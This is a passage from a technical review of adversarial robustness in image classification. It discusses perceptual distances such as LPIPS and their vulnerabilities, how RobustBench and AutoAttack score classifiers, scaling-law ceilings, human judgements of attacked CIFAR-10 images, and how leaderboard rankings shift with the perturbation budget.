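People who chose between two distorted patches were ranking differences they could mostly see. A distance can rank large differences correctly and still misplace the threshold of visibility. More recent training data are even further from that threshold. For NIGHTS, a dataset of synthetic images, people judged which of two pictures was more like a third in respects such as pose, colour and the number of objects.

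Defenders of LPIPS can reply that its developers also validated it with same-or-different judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues later repeated that procedure without the fitted weights, so the visible distortions in the training data cannot explain the correlation they found. The objection is stronger against distances tuned on NIGHTS, a dataset in which two pictures can have very similar content and still be easy to tell apart.

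### Attacks on the distance itself

A neural network calculates LPIPS, so an adversarial perturbation can distort the result. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for perturbations that maximized LPIPS while changing pixel values by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels. For nearly all their test images, LPIPS rose above 0.5, the point at which people see a difference according to a threshold they took from Laidlaw and colleagues. They consider the perturbations nearly imperceptible and conclude that LPIPS is wrong.

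The example is weaker than it looks because many changes of 13 levels are probably visible, in which case a large distance would be correct. People called 39% of pairs different at 8 levels. Also, 0.5 is not an established threshold.

Ghazanfari and colleagues provide better evidence by attacking LPIPS on human preference data. For patches distorted by neural networks, LPIPS agreed with people 83.5% of the time. Agreement dropped to about 69% after an attack changed one or both of the distorted patches by up to 8 levels. Refitting the weights on attacked patches produced R-LPIPS, which agreed with people about 75% of the time under attack.

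LipSim, a later distance from some of the same researchers, mathematically guarantees that a perturbation with a small L2 norm cannot produce a large distance. The guarantee holds because the distance between its network's features for two images is never larger than the L2 distance between the images. Its developers trained it to imitate DreamSim, a distance built on three large image models.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked all of these with a stronger method. They also trained the image-and-text model CLIP to keep its features stable under perturbations of 4 levels, then built distances from it. The next table gives the share of NIGHTS judgements that each distance predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

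| Distance | No attack | L-infinity 4/255 | L2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 72% | 16% | 27% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85% | 33% | 53% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95% | 87% | 85% |

R-LPIPS's accuracy fell from 73% to 7% on the distorted patches used to develop it, even though the perturbation budget was half that of its own evaluation. The two evaluations are not quite comparable, because Croce and colleagues perturbed the original patch instead of its distorted versions. Still, the earlier evaluation was too optimistic. Even the robust CLIP distances fell to about 30% accuracy or below on these patches, so their success on NIGHTS does not extend to fine differences between textures.

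Robust training also raised the untuned CLIP distance's agreement with people on unperturbed images, from 87% to 92% on NIGHTS. This suggests that features that resist small perturbations are closer to the ones people use to compare images.

This kind of robustness is useful for filtering. In one test, ordinary CLIP features identified 92% of unsafe images, but only 4% after an attacker changed their pixel values by up to 8 levels. A robust version still identified 75% of the altered images. The filter should ignore such a perturbation whether or not it is visible, because the content of the image has not changed.

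The same training is a problem for judging visibility because it trains a distance to be insensitive to all perturbations up to 4 or 8 levels, on the assumption that they do not matter to people. Such a distance therefore cannot be used as evidence that 8/255 is invisible.

### What optimising against a distance does to it

An attacker with an LPIPS budget wants visible changes that the distance underrates. Laidlaw and colleagues' derivation of Perceptual PGD makes the incentive explicit. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the features change by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of every feature to every pixel value. The budget is then an ellipsoid, $\lVert J\delta \rVert_2 \le \eta$, and the best step is proportional to

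$$(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss. The inverse enlarges the step in the directions to which the features respond least. If people are also insensitive to those directions, the attack stays hidden. Wherever the features miss something that people can see, the attack will tend to exploit the gap.

A correlation measured on other attacks is therefore weak evidence about images optimised against the distance. Five of the seven attacks in the study did not use LPIPS, and the two that did gave different results. At a bound of 0.5, LPA fooled the classifier on 98% of images, and people called 27% of its image pairs different. The figures for Perceptual PGD were 69% and 9%. This gap would be less informative if Perceptual PGD often stopped short of its bound, which the published averages do not rule out.

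Ghazanfari and colleagues provide another, less clear example. They replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in both attacks, kept the bound at 0.5, and reduced the accuracy of one classifier trained against LPIPS attacks from 9.8% to 0.2%. They call the changes invisible based on printed examples. But R-LPIPS gives smaller values for adversarial noise by design, so the same bound allows larger changes, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

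Optimisation can also be used to test perceptual distances. Wang and Simoncelli's maximum differentiation competition (2008) changes an image as much as possible by one measure while holding another constant, and people then compare the results. This is a much harder test for a distance to pass than correlating with ratings of ready-made images.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, use human judgement instead of a distance formula. Their program produces a set of at most 20 altered images, a person picks those closest to the original, and the program uses the choices to generate the next set. About ten rounds were enough to find images that classifiers got wrong, including classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The search has no distance formula to exploit, although the closest image in a set can still be visibly different from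 the original. The method suits single pictures, but adversarial training needs fresh perturbations for thousands of images many times over, so defences still depend on a distance that a computer can calculate.

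## What robustness benchmarks measure

RobustBench, a leaderboard that made some of the standard budgets into rules, still measures perturbations by pixel norms rather than a perceptual distance. It ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, a percentage that software computes without anyone looking at a perturbed image.

### How a classifier gets its score

The RobustBench software loads a fixed set of test images with their labels, then a trained classifier for a stated norm. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. AutoAttack searches for a perturbation within the budget that makes the classifier answer wrongly. As Croce and colleagues describe it, four attacks run in this order:

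1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
2. The same method with a loss based on the gap between the classifier's score for the correct class and its scores for the others. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect this loss.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs.

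Each attack works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into errors. Robust accuracy is meant to be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y_i$ is the original label of image $x_i$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The label describes the unperturbed photograph and never changes. If an attack turns a horse into something that anyone would call a dog, the classifier still has to answer "horse".

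An attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the classifier, so the published score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, which is usually far below the published score. One older classifier on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, it classifies only 45% of clean images correctly, and the leading entries have no such proof.

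The leaderboard excludes some kinds of defence because they tend to disable the attacks without making the classifier more stable. To be listed, a classifier must have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and not solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues also check whether an attack without access to gradients does better than attacks with it, a warning sign suggested by Carlini and colleagues. In one such case, the original paper claimed 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack gave 18.5%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.4%.

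All these safeguards address whether the search for errors was thorough, not whether a person would notice the perturbations or still agree with the label.

### The scores in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The leading classifier comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

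| Classifier | Clean images | AutoAttack | Lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same, with the MeanSparse modification | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| Best entry from 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

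MeanSparse adds an operation to the finished network. It would rank first under AutoAttack alone, but a version of PGD adapted to that operation lowered its score to 73.10%. The order of the top two therefore depends on which attacks people have tried.

These percentages mean the leading classifier misclassified 632 clean images and 2,629 attacked ones. AutoAttack therefore turned 1,997 correct answers into wrong ones, about a fifth of the test set.

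The ImageNet leaderboard uses the same procedure with a budget of 4/255. Its robustness percentages aren't directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the budget, image size and number of classes all differ.

### A minimum test of stability

Defenders of the benchmark can justify it even if people can see the perturbations. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, a low worst-case loss within the budget means that no allowed perturbation hurts the classifier much. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel-norm perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". A classifier that changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed is unreliable, and a norm ball is a simple place to look for such failures. Croce and colleagues add that a good score does not guarantee safety in use, because attackers may use other methods.

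On their website, the RobustBench developers explain why this kind of robustness is still interesting by listing its uses, most of which are outside security. For example, robust networks can be better starting points for learning new tasks, and their decisions can be easier to interpret. The developers also say they began with pixel norms because researchers had studied them most.

Croce and colleagues offer some evidence that the score captures more than resistance to AutoAttack. Among the classifiers they collected, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on blurred or noisy versions of the images and on similar images from other sources. But they also tended to do better on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the correlation may partly reflect generally better networks. Robust training has costs as well. The average gap between a robust classifier's stated confidence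 and its actual accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary classifier, mostly because the robust ones were underconfident. (A simple rescaling of the scores removes much of this gap.)

The argument from stability works well for a budget of one level. It depends on the original label remaining correct for every image in the ball, an assumption that becomes less safe as the budget grows, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits.

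### A contrived contest

Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic attacker confined to changes nobody can see, and Sharif and colleagues showed that a small norm is not the same as similar appearance. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues more broadly that the bound on perturbations has made the research problem "somewhat contrived" and has kept researchers working on networks that may never solve it.

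Borji argues that errors caused by visible changes matter as much as those caused by invisible ones, and are perhaps more common. The usual reason for requiring an invisible change is that someone might notice and report a visible one, but he replies that nobody can check every input to a system that runs at scale. An attacker can wait until nobody is watching, and a company that verifies millions of faces automatically would lose the benefit of automation if it hired people to inspect them all.

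He therefore proposes a definition without a norm. Let $g(x)$ be the correct label of an image, as determined by experts. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial for a classifier $f$ if

$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq g(x)$$

This covers rotation, blur, occlusion and any other change that leaves the label intact. It also handles a picture of a horse that has been changed into a picture of a dog, since $g$ changes with the picture.

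The definition describes errors better than the one RobustBench uses, but it is much harder to turn into a benchmark. A program that searches for the worst image has to compute $g$ at every step, and a way to compute $g$ would already solve the classification task, as an aligned distance would in Tramèr and colleagues' proof. With a pixel norm, the search can run unattended, but the label the norm implies is sometimes wrong.

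Testing several kinds of perturbation is a practical compromise. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on robustness testing, describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tests 16 classifiers against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across attacks, the classifiers did worse than random guessing. That supports Borji's complaint that success within one norm ball does not carry over to other changes. The exact worst-case accuracy is hard to interpret, though, unless people can still identify the images at the highest strengths.

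At 8 levels, the benchmark's ball contains many visible changes, so the standard CIFAR-10 test already goes beyond the imperceptible changes that Borji says it covers. His concern about the choice of networks is better supported. The top five entries on the 2026 leaderboard are all variants of one design, the WideResNet, and much of their progress comes from more training images.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

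Bartoldson and colleagues asked why robustness on such a small dataset was still far from 100%. To find out whether larger networks and more data would be enough, they trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million adjustable values (parameters), on up to 100 million artificial images. The images came from generators of varying quality. From more than 200 training runs they derived formulas for the loss. One of them, for generated images as good as real ones, is

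$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The loss combines errors on clean and perturbed images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but very slowly. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second about 20 times as many images. The last term, 0.48, never shrinks.

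A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

At a loss of 0.48, the formula predicts a ceiling of 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% by also using the formula to help choose efficient sizes for the network and the dataset. Getting close to the ceiling would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best classifier took. They estimate that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

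The 90% figure is less certain than the formula makes it look. A second formula, which better fits the data from poor generators, has a constant of 0.52, and the same line then gives 87%. For one of the best generators used in the study, the first formula has a constant of 0.56, which gives 84%. All of these figures extend the line well beyond the accuracy of any network in the study, and PGD scores are about a point higher than AutoAttack scores. The experiments provide good evidence that scaling this method brings diminishing returns, but weaker evidence about where the returns stop.

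### People on the images that fooled the classifier

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the remaining errors were the classifier's fault. They asked three members of the research team and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 images that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack.

The participants worked in their homes and offices over several days, using a web page that showed the images in batches of 100. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They labeled the perturbed images first and the clean versions later. The paper does not report the screens, viewing distances or displayed image size.

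The estimate of human accuracy follows from three numbers:

| Step | Images |
|---|---|
| Classifier right under attack, so people assumed right | 7,371 |
| Classifier wrong, people right on average | About 1,675 of 2,629 |
| Total credited to people | About 9,046 of 10,000, or 90.46% |

People thus named about 64% of the difficult images correctly. GPT-4 named 44% correctly, which would give it a total of 85.31%. The participants did not see the other 7,371 images, so Bartoldson and colleagues describe the human figure as an upper bound.

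They also point out that people's scores on these images do not measure how robust people are, because AutoAttack optimised the images against the network. An attack optimised against a particular person might lower that person's score further.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The 2,629 images are unusually hard because they include the 632 that the classifier misnamed even when they were clean. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed versions than on the clean ones. If this means percentage points, people misnamed about 11% of the clean versions. Their overall accuracy with clean images would then be about 97%, and the perturbations would account for between 6 and 7 of the 9.5 points by which their accuracy fell short of 100%.

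The agreement between the human figure of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is therefore suggestive at best, because both numbers could have been several points lower under equally reasonable choices. Networks also don't necessarily fail wherever people do. The pixel values might retain enough information about the horse for a network to recover the original label, even if everyone sees a dog.

The study shows that labels can change at the standard budget. Some of the printed examples show plain features of a bird, deer or dog that the original photographs lack. This is stronger evidence than earlier CIFAR-10 experiments gave, because those used budgets about three times as large. The exact share is uncertain because the study had only three participants, all of whom worked on the project. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and put some images into an online quiz so that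 others could add to the estimate.

### Removing the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues count a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four participants named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 images are valid. In 39% of the 727 invalid images, the classifier and most of the participants gave the same wrong answer, and the rest don't clearly show anything.

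The rule accounts for lucky guesses. If an image contained no trace of its class and all four people guessed at random with low confidence, two or more would be right only about 5% of the time. The rule does not account for photographs that were unrecognisable from the start, so some of the 727 may have been invalid before the attack.

Removing the invalid images leaves a test set of 9,273:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
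|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Classifier's successes plus average human | 90.46% | 96.46% |

On this reading, the benchmark is worth keeping. Most of the classifier's failures still count after the correction, because people could name 1,902 of the images it got wrong. The corrected score also has a clearer target, since careful observers would get close to 100%.

But the correction cannot simply be used to make a new leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among their own classifier's errors, so removing them could only raise its score. AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each classifier, so it may make a photograph of a horse look like a dog when attacking one network but not when attacking another. A second classifier tested on the same 9,273 photographs would still lose points for its own invalid images. A fair ranking would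 require people to check each classifier's errors separately, and in this study, checking one classifier took 5,258 judgements per participant, including those of the clean versions.

The problem may also grow as classifiers improve. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations computed against robust networks mislead people far more than those computed against ordinary networks. Attacks on the classifiers near the top of a robustness leaderboard would then produce more invalid images, and small differences decide the order of those classifiers.

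Invalid images can arise in training too. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker attack they use for training to a test photograph of a horse, and the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on such images would have to learn to label them as horses. The researchers suggest removing these images from training as well, but present this only as a preliminary result.

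### Rankings change with the budget

Even if every label stayed correct, the ranking would depend on the chosen perturbation size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka compare standard adversarial training with a method that leaves the most important parts of each training image unperturbed. This lets a network learn useful but fragile details in those parts. During testing, however, AutoAttack may change every pixel.

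The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks that were all trained at 8/255. Each figure is the average of five runs, and each column is for one budget, stated in levels.

| Images, network and training method | Clean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, standard | 83.9 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, new method | 86.1 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 63.0 | 36.5 |
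| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 74.4 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, new method | 82.3 | 77.7 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 35.1 |
| Birds, ResNet-50, standard | 34.6 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50, new method | 57.2 | 44.0 | 31.7 | 13.7 | 1.6 |

On the WideResNet, the new method leads by about a point at a budget of 1 level and trails by 9 points at 8 levels. The two methods are roughly tied at about 2 levels, where the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. On the smaller ResNet-18, the new method leads at every budget, so it doesn't always lose its lead as the budget grows.

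The reversal is larger on the bird photographs, where the new method is 16 points ahead at 1 level and 3 points behind at 8. The photographs come from the same dataset as those in the survey described earlier, in which people almost always missed perturbations of 1 level and usually noticed those of 8. A leaderboard at 8/255 would therefore give a higher rank to the network that does much worse against the perturbations people almost never notice.

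Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets deserve more weight, because an operator who sees noise in an image can at least work out why the system failed. This argument applies only to systems with an operator. In the automatic systems that Borji has in mind, an unexplained error at 1 level does as much damage as an explicable one at 8, so the result at 8 is just as relevant. The survey doesn't establish the right budget for CIFAR-10, because its participants judged photographs seven times as wide in pixels as CIFAR-10 images.

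The reversals occur with more than one training method. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, took classifiers that RobustBench ranks at a single budget and varied that budget. Under L2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two.

### Reporting accuracy across budgets

The obvious remedy is to publish the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Redgrave and Czajka do this at four budgets. Borji recommends it, and Scionis and colleagues say that guidelines for testing defences have included this recommendation for years.

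A full curve can be computed without a separate attack for every budget. Scionis and colleagues use attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, of size $d(x)$, that makes the classifier mislabel image $x$. The accuracy at any budget ε is then the share of images for which $d(x)$ is larger than ε. The search may miss the smallest perturbation, so, as with AutoAttack, the result is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

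Accuracy curves don't rank two classifiers when the curves cross. Scionis and colleagues propose a single score that doesn't require choosing a perturbation budget. They take the highest accuracy that any classifier in the collection achieves at each perturbation size, then add up how far a given classifier falls short of it over the whole range.

Such a score still contains a choice, because someone has to decide where the range ends and how much each part of it counts. The WideResNet results make this easy to check. If accuracy changes in a straight line between the tested budgets, the averages are:

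| Range of budgets | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 levels | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| 0 to 4 levels | 75.6% | 75.2% |
| 0 to 8 levels | 65.7% | 62.5% |

The new method scores better if the range ends at 2 levels and worse if it ends at 4 or 8. An average over the whole range also gives the step from 7 to 8 levels as much weight as the step from 0 to 1, although larger perturbations are easier to see and more likely to change the label. If the range continues until every classifier fails, much of the score may come from images people can no longer name.

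Two further curves, measured with people on the same images, would give a basis for choosing the range. One would show the share of viewers who notice the perturbation at each size, and the other the share who still give the original label. Someone whose system has a human inspector could then compare classifiers over the sizes that inspectors miss. For an unattended system, the comparison could cover all the sizes at which the label holds. Bartoldson and colleagues' study provides a rough point on the second curve. At 8 levels, with AutoAttack aimed at their classifier, the original label still fits at most about 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images.
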